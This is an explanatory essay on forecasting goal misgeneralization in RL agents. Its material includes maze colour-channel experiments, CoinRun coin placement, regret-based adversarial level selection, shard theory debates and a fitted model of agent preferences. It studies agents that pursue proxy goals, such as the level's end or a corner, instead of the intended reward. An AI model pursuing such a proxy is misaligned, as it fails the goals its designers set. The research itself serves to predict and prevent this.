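This account predicts that agents' preferences should be about as divided over the red line as over the green one. They weren't in the mazes with textured backgrounds, and the researchers suspected that the textures were responsible because they contain more of some colours than others. When the researchers trained 100 new agents on black backgrounds, the results for red and green lines became much more similar. The strong preference for the gem over the red line therefore depended partly on the background.

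They also gave these agents a choice between a red line and a green line. The agents split about evenly, and many had only a weak preference, perhaps because they used both channels. If relying on green makes the red line hard to see, agents that prefer the green line should also prefer the gem to the red line. They generally did. Preference for the green line accounted for 56 per cent of the variation between agents in preference for the gem (R² = 0.56).

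Ramanauskas and Şimşek had expected a stronger relationship. Random variation in the test levels can't explain much of the rest, because with 1,000 levels the standard error of each agent's preference is at most 1.6 percentage points. Some of it could come from fitting a straight line to preferences that level off near 20 and 80 per cent. But some agents clearly don't fit. One preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, which suggests it had learned something about shape as well as colour.

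The 56 per cent figure also doesn't measure forecasting, because the researchers used one choice by a trained agent to explain another choice by the same agent. To predict either choice, they would have needed to know the agent's preferred channel before training.

They do report two expectations about new experiments. One was that the difference between red and green lines would disappear on a grey background, where every line is visible in all three channels. It did disappear, but the agents also became less competent.

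Their other prediction was wrong. They trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background, where only the red channel contains any information about the line. Because the agents had no choice of channel, the researchers expected them to learn the intended goal and prefer a yellow line to a red gem. Instead, the agents split roughly evenly between the two, and the researchers don't know why.

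One possible reason is that a yellow line also appears in the green channel, where these agents had never seen a line. In other tests, the agents seemed to avoid green and blue lines, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that they may have perceived them as walls. If some agents also avoided the green in a yellow line, that could explain part of the split. We could not then predict an agent's choices just from the channel it uses to find its target, because it might also avoid objects based on what appears in the other channels.

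### Colour and shape are the wrong categories

People see yellow as a single colour, but the network receives it as two signals that happened to occur together in training. A forecast that lists only "colour" and "shape" as candidate goals therefore leaves out a distinction that affects the result.

General rankings of features have the same problem. A finding that colour is more salient than shape holds for some images and networks but not others. Brown and Young found in 2026 that shape outweighed colour in another maze. Even within one game, the background can change how visible an object is in each channel. A forecaster has to measure salience on the actual images and network, and may have to do so for each seed.

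### Agents that differ only in their seed

The maze experiments extend what D'Amour and colleagues found about seeds in supervised models to the goals of agents.

They also show that agents trained from different seeds can agree in one test without having learned the same goal. Most of the 100 agents trained with textured backgrounds chose the yellow gem over the red line, but their choices differed in the test with the green line. The CoinRun agents all generally ran past the coin, but they too might differ in a test that nobody has run.

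To look for rarer differences, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line on a black background. White is visible in all three channels, so the agents had more ways to learn the task. They then tested every agent on 11 different choices between two objects, with 1,000 levels for each choice.

A few agents behaved unlike the rest. Only one highly competent agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. Another agent did worse than random movement when each line appeared in only one colour channel, and it strongly preferred purple lines. Two seemed to ignore the blue channel, since they didn't prefer the original white line to a yellow one. One competent agent had no colour preference.

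These results should be treated with some caution, because the researchers searched a large set of results for anything unusual. With 22 measurements per agent, a few are bound to stand out in some combination, and the researchers themselves dismiss one oddity as almost certainly a statistical artefact. Chance in the test levels is less likely to explain a strong preference that holds across 1,000 levels.

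A behaviour found once in 512 agents is easy to miss. If its true rate is 1 in 512, an experiment with 10 seeds has about a 2 per cent chance of showing it at least once, and one with 100 seeds has about an 18 per cent chance. Reaching a 95 per cent chance would take around 1,530 seeds. The true rate is also uncertain, because with only one example it could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.005 to 1.1 per cent.

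For results like these, the best available forecast may be a distribution, such as 50 per cent of agents relying on red and 50 per cent on green. Even if those proportions are exactly right, they don't help us predict which channel a particular agent will use.

Salience might help predict how much agents trained with different seeds will differ. In the experiments by Scimeca and colleagues, colour needed about a quarter as many parameters as the next cue, and nearly all the networks relied on it, whatever their initial weights. A yellow line is almost equally visible in the red and green channels, and some agents relied on red and others on green. This suggests that the smaller the gap in salience, the more the outcome depends on the seed. Two cases chosen after the results were known can't establish this, but researchers could test it by varying the gap and counting how many agents learn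 each feature.

Forecasting individual agents might also be possible. The seed fixes the initial weights, so a forecaster could check whether a decoder finds the line more easily through the red or the green channel in each untrained network, then predict that the agent will rely on that channel. Hermann and Lampinen used the same initial weights throughout their image experiments, so their results don't show whether their method can predict differences between seeds. In the maze, the seed also determined the training levels. If the levels matter more than the weights, checking the untrained network won't be enough. Training several agents from the same weights on different levels would show how much each contributes.

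### Measuring the coin, the wall and the position

Researchers could have measured the salience of the coin and the end wall in CoinRun before training any agent. The network design was known, and the program that generates the levels could have produced frames with only the coin, only the wall, both or neither. Researchers could then have tested whether decoders could detect each object from the activity of untrained networks with many different seeds.

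Langosco and colleagues don't report a measurement of this kind. Their evidence about the coin and the wall comes from the critic's estimates and from maps of which pixels affected those estimates, both taken after training. By then, training may have strengthened the features the network used and suppressed the others, so these results can't show whether the coin or the wall was more salient at the start.

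A forecaster could have made a rough guess, from size alone, that the network would rely on the end wall. The wall is tall, the coin is small, and networks tend to rely on the object that covers more pixels. This guess matches what the critic learned, but here it was made after the result was known. Size is also a poor substitute for measuring how well a network detects an object, because the wall's colour could blend into the background while the coin stands out.

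This comparison would have produced a wrong forecast for the actor, whichever object was more salient. The actor learned to move right, which isn't a feature of the image. A network can favour an action by raising that action's output for every image. A decoder has nothing to detect here, so a list of features ranked by salience leaves out the goal the actor learned.

The corner maze causes a similar problem. The corner is in every image, so testing whether a decoder can detect its presence would be meaningless. Scimeca and colleagues don't provide a figure for position either. The objects in their images appeared at 32 horizontal and 32 vertical positions, but position wasn't among the cues the study compared.

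Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained agents that went to the corner even though their input clearly marked the cheese. Salience can therefore explain the result only if the corner was even easier for the agents to use than the cheese.

Counting parameters could test that explanation, because the method works for whole policies as well as for features. A researcher could write one program that always goes to the corner and another that always goes to the cheese, run both in mazes with the cheese in random places, and train networks of increasing size to imitate each program. Both programs need to find a route through the maze, so any difference in the size of the smallest network that succeeds would come mainly from how hard the target is to identify. If imitating the corner program took a smaller network, salience would have predicted the goal that the agents learned.

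## How much contrary evidence removes a proxy goal

Researchers often explain wrong goals by pointing to spurious correlations, which are patterns that hold in the training data but not elsewhere. In the original CoinRun experiment, the coin and the end of the level both predicted reward perfectly, so we can't use this explanation to work out which goal the agent would learn.

The explanation can make predictions when the proxy sometimes fails during training. If designers move the coin away from the end of some training levels, reaching the coin still predicts reward perfectly, but reaching the end no longer does. An agent that always learned the most reliable predictor would pursue the coin after very few such levels. Real agents keep heading for the end despite more contrary evidence than that, so a useful theory has to predict how much evidence it takes to remove the proxy goal.

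### The price of following the proxy

The simplest answer extends a proof by Abdel Sadek and colleagues. In their proof, α is the share of levels that distinguish the proxy goal from the intended one, and training can stop when the agent's return is within ε of the best possible. If an agent following the proxy loses a share L of the reward in each of these levels, the proxy can remain after training only if αL ≤ ε.

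If ε is 1 per cent, a proxy that loses half the reward in each distinguishing level could survive until 2 per cent of levels were distinguishing. A proxy that loses a tenth could survive until 10 per cent were. If ε is similar in two games, a forecaster could measure it in one and use it to predict the share of distinguishing levels needed to remove a proxy in the other.

This rule ignores the order in which a network learns things. Two papers on supervised learning explain why the order matters.

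### How an imperfect proxy survives

Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2021) described one mechanism in *Gradient Starvation*. With the usual classification loss, a network learns mostly from examples it gets wrong or is unsure about. Once a single feature lets it classify most examples confidently, those examples produce only tiny gradients (the signals that adjust the weights), so other useful features get little further training.

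A small model shows how this works. Each example has a label of +1 or −1. The intended feature always equals the label, while the proxy has the opposite sign in a share α of the examples. The model computes u × proxy + v × intended feature and answers +1 if the total is positive. Suppose it picks up the proxy so quickly that u finishes adjusting while v is still zero. Under logistic loss, u then settles at

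u = ln((1 − α)/α)

and the average gradient pushing v upward has fallen from 0.5 to 2α(1 − α).

| Share of examples where the proxy is wrong | Weight on the proxy, u | Gradient on the intended feature |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Grows without limit | Shrinks toward 0 |
| 1% | 4.6 | 0.02 |
| 10% | 2.2 | 0.18 |

When the proxy fails on 1 per cent of examples (α = 0.01), the model learns the intended feature about 25 times more slowly than it would have at the start, even though this feature is never wrong. Half of the remaining gradient comes from the examples where the proxy fails.

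Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2021) found in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* that a linear classifier can keep relying on a proxy for a very long time during training, even when the best solution would ignore it. They call this statistical skew. In the small model, v grows only as fast as the logarithm of the training time, while u falls to about half its earlier value and stays there, so the proxy's share of the decision shrinks very slowly. If u always adjusts immediately, v takes about 16 times as long to overtake u when α is 1 per cent as when α is 10 per cent.

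Something similar can happen in PPO. Once the critic predicts the reward and the agent nearly always takes the rewarded action, the advantage is close to zero and the action's probability has little room to rise.

Exceptions also give an agent less information than they give a classifier. Each exception in a classifier's training data comes with the correct answer, but an agent that runs past a coin only gets less reward than its critic predicted. To learn that coins are valuable, it has to reach one by accident or through random exploration.

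### Moving the coin

Langosco and colleagues trained CoinRun agents with the coin placed randomly in different shares of the training levels. When that share was just 2 per cent, the agents ran past misplaced coins much less often, and larger shares reduced this further. Abdel Sadek and colleagues later wrote that a 2 per cent share prevents goal misgeneralization, but Langosco and colleagues claimed only that it "greatly improved" the result.

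The proxy reduced these agents' reward very little. In Armstrong and colleagues' test, a standard agent missed about 41 per cent of randomly placed coins. At that rate, running to the end would lose 0.02 × 0.41, or about 0.8 per cent, of the reward. This estimate is probably too high, because it assumes that a coin-seeking agent would collect every coin.

The failures may still have made up a larger share of training frames than of episodes. An agent that misses the coin can stand at the end wall until the episode reaches its limit of 1,000 steps. If successful episodes last about 100 steps and every miss runs to the limit, the 0.8 per cent of episodes in which the agent misses the coin provide nearly 8 per cent of the training frames. Many of those frames show the end wall, and no reward follows them. The critic lacked this evidence in the original experiment.

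Shah and colleagues instead varied the coin's position within the last 20 per cent of the level during training, and their agents then collected coins placed anywhere. In videos they published, such an agent still dodges monsters and obstacles on its way to the coin.

This change is much larger than it sounds. The program chose positions in steps of 10 per cent of the level's length, so the coin lay 80, 90 or 100 per cent of the way along. If each position was equally likely, two-thirds of the levels had a coin short of the end. An agent that ran right and missed 41 per cent of those coins would have lost about 27 per cent of its reward, more than 30 times as much as in the 2 per cent experiment. We therefore can't infer from this result how few distinguishing levels are enough, but the coins in them needn't be spread across the whole level, since agents that had seen coins only near the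 end also went for coins near the start.

The two experiments also used different agents. Shah and colleagues trained theirs with the V-MPO algorithm and gave them a memory, which could help an agent return to a coin it had passed. They averaged results over ten seeds, but kept the version of each agent that earned the most reward during training.

In another test, Shah and colleagues made the coin invisible to the agent they had trained with coins only at the end of the level. It earned almost the same reward as when it could see the coin. This is good evidence that the agent collected misplaced coins by accident.

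### A corner that is rarely right

Langosco and colleagues also varied where the cheese appeared in the maze, placing it randomly within a square region at the top right whose side ranged from 1 to 16. As the region grew, agents did better in mazes where the cheese could be anywhere. But the agents kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large, which the researchers found somewhat surprising.

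It is surprising if we think of the proxy as the exact corner. In a 5-by-5 region, the cheese is in the corner square in at most about a tenth of mazes, so an agent that went there and stayed would miss the cheese in most mazes.

An agent can rely on location and lose much less reward by heading for the corner first and then looking for cheese nearby. If this adds 20 steps to its route in a 5-by-5 region, the detour reduces the reward by about 2 per cent with a discount factor of 0.999. An 80-step detour in a 16-by-16 region would reduce it by about 8 per cent. An agent that turned toward the cheese as soon as it came close would lose even less.

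The share of levels that distinguish a proxy from the intended goal therefore depends on which proxy the forecaster considers. With a 5-by-5 region, nearly every level penalizes staying in the corner, but hardly any level penalizes going to the region and then finding the cheese. A forecaster who considered only the exact corner would have wrongly expected a small region to remove the location proxy.

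### The same loss with different results

Abdel Sadek and colleagues measured the effect of rare distinguishing levels more systematically, in three games of their own. Each game uses a 13-by-13 grid and episodes of at most 128 steps.

- The corner game is their version of the corner maze, with the cheese in a random place in distinguishing levels.
- In the dish game, the cheese lies on a dish in ordinary levels and apart from it in distinguishing ones. Only the cheese earns a reward, but touching either object ends the episode.
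- In the keys-and-chests game, ordinary levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, while distinguishing levels have 10 keys and 3 chests.

The experiments varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from 0.001 to 10 per cent, and also tested 0 and 100 per cent. Under ordinary training, which draws new levels from a fixed mixture, agents in the corner and keys games learned the wrong goal until about 10 per cent of the levels were distinguishing. In the dish game, 1 per cent was enough to prevent this.

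The agents that failed in the dish game still reached the dish, so they had kept their skills, like the agents in the corner game. In the keys game, the researchers looked for the wrong goal by counting the keys an agent was carrying, since an agent can't use more than three keys when there are only three chests.

Lost reward doesn't explain the difference between the corner and the dish. On a 13-by-13 grid without walls, an agent that goes straight to the corner would miss about 71 to 93 per cent of randomly placed cheese, and one that goes straight to the dish would miss about 83 to 95 per cent. The lower figures assume that the agent takes a shortest route that passes through the cheese whenever there is one. Walls change these figures, but they affect both games. The table gives rough estimates of how much reward an agent loses by following the proxy in each experiment.

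| Game | Distinguishing levels | Reward lost by following the proxy | Goal learned in ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | 2% | About 0.8% | Mostly the coin |
| Dish | 1% | 0.8–1.0% | Cheese |
| Corner | 1% | 0.7–0.9% | Corner |
| Corner | About 10% | 7–9% | Cheese |
| Keys and chests | About 10% | At most 1.2% from delay, more if chests stay closed | Chests |

When following the proxy goal would lose roughly 0.8 per cent of the reward, the agents went to the cheese in the dish game but to the corner in the corner game, so no single ε fits both results. Lost reward could explain a tenfold difference in the share of contrary evidence needed to remove the proxy goal only if corner-seeking agents found about 90 per cent of the cheese by accident, and their low scores rule that out.

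Another experiment changed how prominent the proxy was without changing any rewards. In the main version of the dish game, the agent's input has one layer for the cheese but six identical layers for the dish, which the researchers added to encourage the wrong goal. With only one dish layer, ordinary training was fairly robust even when distinguishing levels were rare. Adding more dish layers made ordinary training much more likely to produce the wrong goal.

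A forecast of the necessary share must therefore account for both how often the proxy fails and how easily the network learns it. Extra layers can't fully explain how much contrary evidence a proxy survives, because the corner proxy survived more than a dish with six layers did, even though the input has no separate layer for the corner.

CoinRun may have needed so few distinguishing levels because its agent often hits misplaced coins by accident, while a corner-seeking agent rarely finds the cheese. These accidents reduce the reward lost by pursuing the proxy, but they also let the agent learn that an object in an unusual place leads to reward. To test this, researchers could vary how often the cheese lies on the way to the corner and adjust the share of distinguishing levels to keep the total reward lost constant.

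The length of training matters too. In the dish game, agents trained with 0.1 per cent distinguishing levels still went to the dish after 200 million steps, but gradually stopped doing so as training continued toward 1.5 billion. The lower the share of distinguishing levels, the less the extra training helped. These results fit both the lost-reward rule, if ε falls during training, and the slow decline in the small model. Even in the first 200 million steps, the agents had plenty of chances to learn. Episodes last at most 128 steps, so agents played at least 1.5 million of them, including more than 1,500 in distinguishing levels at the 0.1 per cent share.

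### Letting an adversary choose the levels

Designers need to know which proxy the agent might learn to add distinguishing levels by hand. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proposed finding such levels through regret, the difference between the best possible return and the agent's return. An adversary chooses levels where the agent's regret is high, and the agent trains on them. If the agent ignores cheese outside the corner, its regret is highest in levels where the cheese is elsewhere, so the adversary chooses those.

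Let G(π, Λ) be the average regret of policy π over a distribution of levels Λ. The method, called minimax expected regret, looks for the policy with the smallest worst-case regret:

min over π of [max over Λ of G(π, Λ)]

Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that this prevents goal misgeneralization, as long as the adversary can choose any distribution of levels. They first show that if the agent can see the whole level, a single policy can act optimally in every level, so the smallest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of this minimum therefore has a regret of at most ε on any distribution the adversary could choose, including the distribution of levels that the agent meets after training.

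Ordinary training offers no such guarantee. If α is no larger than ε, ordinary training can produce a policy that loses more than βC after training, where β is the new share of distinguishing levels and C is a lower bound on what the proxy loses in each. For example, if ε = 0.02, α = 0.01, β = 1 and C = 0.8, it could produce a policy that loses more than 0.8, while a policy that meets the minimax condition loses at most 0.02.

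The theorem is unusual as a forecast because its guarantee covers any proxy an agent might learn, without requiring a list of proxies. But the rewards must be correct in the levels that distinguish the proxy from the intended goal, and the adversary must be able to produce those levels. The guarantee can also weaken when the agent sees only part of a level, as in CoinRun, because there may be no single policy that is optimal in every level.

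The adversary also has to choose levels with high regret, not just low returns. An unsolvable level gives low returns but has zero regret, since no policy could do better. When the researchers tried an adversary that chose levels for low returns, about 80 per cent of its levels in the corner game were unsolvable, compared with 18 per cent of ordinary levels, and the agents trained on them performed poorly everywhere.

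The team approximated the ideal adversary with two existing methods. One, a form of prioritized level replay, stores 4,096 high-regret levels and trains the agent on them repeatedly. The other, ACCEL, also makes edited copies of these levels. In the main experiments, ACCEL's edits couldn't turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one.

Both methods need an estimate of regret. A practical estimate compares the agent's latest return in a level with its best return there so far. The researchers also tried an idealized estimate that uses the exact best possible return, which is feasible to calculate in these small mazes but generally not elsewhere.

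In the corner game with 1 per cent distinguishing levels, ordinary training failed to prevent the wrong goal, but every combination of method and estimate succeeded. ACCEL with exact regret was robust in all three games at every positive share of distinguishing levels tested, down to 0.001 per cent.

The practical estimate of regret worked poorly in the keys game, where ACCEL did worse than ordinary training. Distinguishing levels had only three chests, so agents seldom achieved a high return there by chance. The best recorded return was therefore too low, which made the estimated regret too low as well. The estimate can be low even when an agent has never discovered the intended behaviour, just as it is when the agent has mastered the level.

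When the original mixture contained no distinguishing levels, the adversaries had none to select, and the agents learned the wrong goal. ACCEL prevented this failure even without such levels in the mixture when the researchers let its edits move the cheese freely. However, this only works if the designers have already let the adversary change the cheese's position.

The team tested individual successful agents in one maze with the cheese in each of 122 positions, and some agents still failed when it was in certain positions. Training with an adversary also took about twice as long.

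Abdel Sadek and colleagues also ran an experiment that helps to interpret Shah and colleagues' result with the last 20 per cent of the level. They restricted the cheese in distinguishing levels to a region around the corner and varied the region's size. Agents given ordinary training did poorly at every size when tested with the cheese anywhere, even when the training region covered the whole maze. In CoinRun, by contrast, coins near the end of the level were enough, perhaps because they appeared in up to two-thirds of the levels.

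### More than tie-breaking

Alexander Turner, an AI safety researcher, objected to a common description of how agents acquire goals, in which training selects the policies that earn the most reward and inductive biases only break ties between them. He pointed to the maze agent trained with the cheese in a 5-by-5 region, which later did not reliably go to either the cheese or the corner. Going to the corner had often earned the agent nothing in training, so if training selected for reward first, he argued, the agent should always go to the cheese.

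Turner took this as evidence for shard theory, which describes an agent as a collection of influences that become stronger or weaker in different situations. One person replied that nobody holds the view Turner was attacking. They argued that if inductive biases only broke ties, training would nearly always produce a policy that memorized its training data, which no one predicts.

The 5-by-5 agent is weaker evidence against tie-breaking than Turner suggested. Its mixed behaviour appears when the cheese is outside the training region, so it never reduced the agent's reward in training. An agent that heads for the corner region and goes to any cheese it gets near could earn nearly all the training reward and still behave this way.

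The corner game provides stronger evidence for Turner's conclusion. Once 1 per cent of levels distinguished the two goals, seeking the cheese earned more reward than going to the corner. Agents learned to go to the corner anyway, so their inductive biases outweighed a small difference in reward.

The researchers who studied the 5-by-5 agent's network in 2023 also tried to predict the agent's choices. They looked at the decision square, where the route to the cheese separates from the route to the corner, and fitted a regression with four features of the maze. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* reports that the regression correctly predicted whether the agent would reach the cheese in 83.3 per cent of new mazes. The agent reached the cheese in 69.1 per cent of these mazes, so the regression eliminated almost half of the errors that would come from always predicting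 success.

Three of the features were distances:

- the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese;
- the straight-line distance between those two points;
- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top right corner.

The agent was less likely to go to the cheese when the cheese was farther from the decision square in a straight line. If the agent simply weighed two discounted rewards, its choice should depend only on the number of steps, so the team considered this result evidence against that model.

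The two distances from the decision square to the cheese have a correlation of 0.886, so they are hard to separate. In a second set of 10,000 runs, the straight-line distance stopped being useful in some versions of the regression. The fourth feature appeared to be a statistical artefact.

The agent may also have trouble locating the cheese. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy* examined one channel of the network that becomes more active when the agent needs to go up to reach the cheese. In mazes like those in training, the cheese was almost always in that direction when the channel's total activation was above 30. The signal was less reliable when the cheese was outside the region where it appeared during training. Some apparent choices of the corner could therefore be errors in perception, which a theory of goals wouldn't be expected to predict.

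In *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results*, posted under his online name, TurnTrout, Turner invited readers to record their predictions before seeing his team's findings. He explained that the team members had also written down their own predictions throughout the project to reduce hindsight bias.

The questions covered how the agent would generalize, whether its actor and critic would agree, and whether researchers could change its goal without damaging its ability to solve mazes. On the last question, one reader gave a probability of 30 per cent and another about 12 per cent.

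These are forecasts of research findings about an agent that already existed, not of what training would produce. The agent's designers had published its general behaviour. The regression has the same limitation, because its coefficients were fitted to the trained agent's behaviour. It can predict what this agent will do in a new maze, but not what another agent will learn from a different training region.

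A later exchange came closer to a forecast about training. One reader predicted that a slight change to the training process might turn the agent into a pure cheese-finder, while Turner expected that many slight changes would not. The earlier experiment with regions of different sizes supports Turner's view for one kind of change, since agents kept using location until the region was quite large. But that evidence was already public when they disagreed, so Turner can't be credited with a successful forecast.

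### Following the other paddle

Researchers designed these games to contain a proxy. Pong, the Atari game in which two paddles hit a ball back and forth, contains one by accident. The computer-controlled opponent moves its paddle up and down to follow the ball, so the paddle's position roughly indicates where the ball is.

*Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) found that agents trained on Pong relied on the opponent's paddle. The agents played much worse when the researchers hid the opponent, even though they could still see the ball, which was all they needed to see.

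The proxy is imperfect even in ordinary games, since the agent scores when the opponent sometimes fails to keep up with the ball. But small errors in the proxy may not make the agent miss, because a paddle can return a ball that doesn't hit its centre. A forecaster would therefore have to count how often the difference between the two positions makes the agent miss, because counting every difference would overstate the contrary evidence.

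It is less clear that the agent has a wrong goal. It loses much of its ability to play when the opponent is hidden, which looks more like a capability failure. A clearer test would leave the opponent visible but stop it from tracking the ball. If the agent skilfully followed the opponent's paddle while the ball went past, it would be pursuing a proxy, but if it moved erratically, it would only have lost a cue it needed.

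Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2025) extended this work to other Atari games in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*. They changed the games in ways that should have made them easier, and found that agents performed much worse but human players did not. The agents' shortcuts were unplanned, so they could help address the bias toward specially designed examples. A forecaster could examine the unmodified games, predict the shortcut an agent will learn in each, and then test the predictions on the altered versions.

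## A fitted model that predicts preferences from training history

A forecast based on simplicity or salience needs a number for how simple or visible each feature is, and nobody had published such numbers for CoinRun or the corner maze before training the agents. In a May 2026 preprint, Brown and Young estimate such numbers from agents' behaviour. They trained many agents on closely related tasks, fitted a small model to the agents' choices, and used it to predict the choices of agents with other training histories.

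The agents move through 8-by-8 mazes in which each cell has a 20 per cent chance of being a wall. Each maze contains a goal object with a fixed colour and shape, such as a red cross. Reaching the object gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, and every other step gives a reward of -0.1. Episodes also end after 200 steps. The agent and the object start each episode in random free cells of a new maze, so the reward is tied to the object's colour and shape but not to any place or direction. An agent that has seen only red crosses can earn the full reward by going to red things, to crosses, or to any object.

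The goals were objects in three colours (black, red and blue) and four shapes (cross, plus, diamond and ring). Brown and Young first trained one agent on each of the 12 combinations, using PPO for 3 million steps. They then trained copies of each agent for a second stage on each of the eight red or black objects. They left out blue second goals because red and blue each occupy one colour channel and should behave alike. The two stages produced 108 agents. Another 190 agents trained with a distractor, a second object that did not affect the reward, for a total of 298.

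For the tests, the researchers added one colour (green) and two shapes (the circle and the hollow diamond) that had never belonged to a goal. The resulting 24 objects form 276 pairs. Every agent played 100 episodes with each pair, and the researchers recorded how often it reached each object first and how often it reached neither.

Most of these pairs have no right answer. The reward for reaching red crosses doesn't determine whether a blue cross is better than a red ring. Brown and Young therefore use the term "goal generalisation" rather than "goal misgeneralisation", but the forecasting problem is the same as in CoinRun.

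### What the agents preferred

The researchers first checked whether the agents had stable preferences. They gave each object a score for each agent and assumed that the odds of an agent choosing one object over another depend only on the difference between the two objects' scores. Under this assumption, an agent that chooses A over B 70 per cent of the time and B over C 70 per cent of the time must choose A over C about 84 per cent of the time.

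The researchers fitted the scores to three-quarters of each agent's object pairs using the Elo method, which is also used to rank chess players. Excluding near-ties, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often in 89.73 per cent of the remaining pairs. The training rewards did not require the agents to be this consistent.

In *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning*, Dorn, Alex and Krueger report a less encouraging result from another simple environment. Their agents pursued a mixture of possible goals, and the choice among them was "often inexplicable". Both findings could be right, since Brown and Young's scores are averages over 100 random mazes. An agent can choose crosses 80 per cent of the time even if no one can explain why it went the other way in a particular maze.

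To see what the 108 agents trained without distractors had learned, Brown and Young averaged the scores of all objects that share a feature. Shape mostly outweighed colour, the reverse of the result in the yellow-line maze. The difference may come from the size of the objects in the images. Each object here fills a 16-by-16-pixel cell, while the objects in the yellow-line maze shrank to four pixels or fewer, which leaves little room for a shape.

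The ranking also had exceptions. The agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, but the agent trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and had only a weak preference for diamonds. Black was the weakest feature, probably because the walls of the maze are black too.

Agents kept preferences from the first stage of training after the second. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross learned to value crosses, but it still preferred blue objects and diamonds much more strongly than an agent trained only on the red cross did. The researchers found the same pattern across the two-stage agents when they compared each feature of the first goal with controls that replaced it with another feature. Agents whose goals had included more distinct features also went to more kinds of object.

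When the two goals shared a feature, however, the shared feature blocked the new one. After training on a red diamond and then on a red cross, an agent valued red more than before, but it valued crosses far less than an agent trained only on the red cross did. The order of the stages therefore mattered, and a cross often ended up with much less value when it was in the second goal than when it was in the first. When the goals had nothing in common, the researchers saw no strong effect of order.

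Brown and Young connect these results to gradient starvation and to loss of plasticity, the tendency of networks to become worse at learning new things as training goes on. But a general loss of plasticity can't fully explain blocking, because all the agents compared had been through two stages of training, and they learned the new feature less well when the first goal had shared something with the second.

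### From a training history to a choice

Brown and Young's model, latent policy gradients, replaces the agent's 4.8-million-parameter network with ten numbers and simulates how training would change those numbers.

1. Ten entries, φ, describe an object, one for each of the four colours and six shapes. The entries for the object's own colour and shape are 1, and the rest are 0.
2. Ten latent weights, w, describe the agent. They all start at the same value.
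3. A saliency matrix, S, turns the weights into a value for each object, v = φ · Sw. The entries on the diagonal of S control how quickly training on a feature gives it value. The other entries allow training on one feature to raise or lower the value of another.
4. The probability that the agent reaches object *a* rather than object *b* or neither is exp(v_a) / (exp(v_a) + exp(v_b) + 1). The 1 stands for reaching neither, which has a fixed value of zero.
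5. For each training stage, the model adjusts w in 100 small steps to increase Π + τh(Π). Here Π is the probability of reaching the goal, and h(Π) is its entropy, which is highest when Π is one half. The second stage starts from the weights that the first one produced.
6. An outer loop adjusts S, τ and the starting weight until the predicted choices come as close as possible to the observed ones, measured by KL divergence.

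S has entries only on and above its diagonal, so the model has 57 fitted numbers in total. Every agent shares these numbers, so two agents differ in the model only in their training histories.

The entropy term keeps the goal's value from growing without limit. On a stage with no distractor, the gradient is

(1 − τv) × σ(v)(1 − σ(v)) × Sᵀφ

where σ is the logistic function, which turns a value into a probability. The gradient reaches zero when v = 1/τ. The fitted τ is 0.698, so training stops when the goal has a value of about 1.43. At that value, the modelled agent reaches its goal 81 per cent of the time when no other object is present.

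The weights move only in the direction Sᵀφ, so we can work out where they end up without simulating the steps:

new w = old w + [(1/τ − v) / ‖Sᵀφ‖²] × Sᵀφ

The weight vectors w that give the goal a value of exactly 1/τ form a hyperplane, a flat surface with one dimension fewer than the space around it. Training moves w to the nearest point on that hyperplane, and a second stage of training then moves it to the nearest point on another. This explains why early goals persist, since the second move changes w along only one direction and leaves the parts of w at right angles to that direction unchanged.

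The same geometry appears in simpler learners. *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?* (2022) shows that a linear model trained on tasks one after another projects its previous solution onto the set of solutions to each new task. *From Continual Learning to SGD and Back* (2025) proves that learning each task is equivalent to one step of the Kaczmarz method for solving systems of linear equations. How much such a learner forgets depends on the angles between its tasks, which are set by S in Brown and Young's model.

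For example, suppose the weights start at zero and the agent trains with a red cross as its goal. The value of any other object is then 1.43 times its similarity to the red cross, divided by the red cross's similarity to itself. The similarity of two objects is the sum of four entries of SSᵀ, one for each pairing of a feature of one object with a feature of the other.

| Object | Sum of entries in SSᵀ | Similarity to red cross | Value |
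|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 4.516 − 0.414 − 0.414 + 8.882 | 12.570 | 1.43 |
| Blue cross | −0.477 − 0.125 − 0.414 + 8.882 | 7.866 | 0.90 |
| Red ring | 4.516 − 0.414 + 0.449 − 1.456 | 3.095 | 0.35 |

The blue cross has a higher value mainly because the entry for cross with cross, 8.882, is nearly twice the entry for red with red. The difference in value is 0.54, so the model predicts that when the agent reaches one of the two objects, it will be the blue cross about 63 per cent of the time.

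Starting the weights at zero simplifies the arithmetic but understates the preference for the blue cross over the red ring. The fitted starting weight is −0.372, which Brown and Young read as a slight initial reluctance to pursue anything. Multiplying it by S gives features different starting values, such as −0.27 for a cross and −0.92 for a ring. The blue cross then ends at 0.57 and the red ring at −1.34, which raises the blue cross's share to 87 per cent. The similarity table therefore can't be read by itself as a list of preferences.

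### Blocking and the Rescorla-Wagner model

We can use the published matrix to check whether the model reproduces blocking. The table below gives the model's predictions for three training histories. For each history, we start from the fitted weight and run each stage until the values settle.

| Training | Value of blue cross | Value of red ring | Blue cross chosen, when the agent reaches either |
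|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 0.57 | −1.34 | 87% |
| Red diamond, then red cross | −0.79 | −0.16 | 35% |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 0.18 | −0.22 | 60% |

All three agents trained on the red cross, but the model predicts that the one trained on the red diamond first will prefer the red ring. When that agent first sees a red cross, the value it has already learned for red brings the cross's total to about −0.04, compared with −1.38 for an untrained agent. The total therefore needs to rise by less in the second stage, and part of that increase goes to red. These are the model's predictions rather than measurements, but they match the pattern that Brown and Young observed.

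One detail of the training curves also fits this account. Performance usually dropped at the start of the second stage and then recovered quickly, but for some pairs of goals it did not drop, because the new goal had a feature that the agent was already pursuing.

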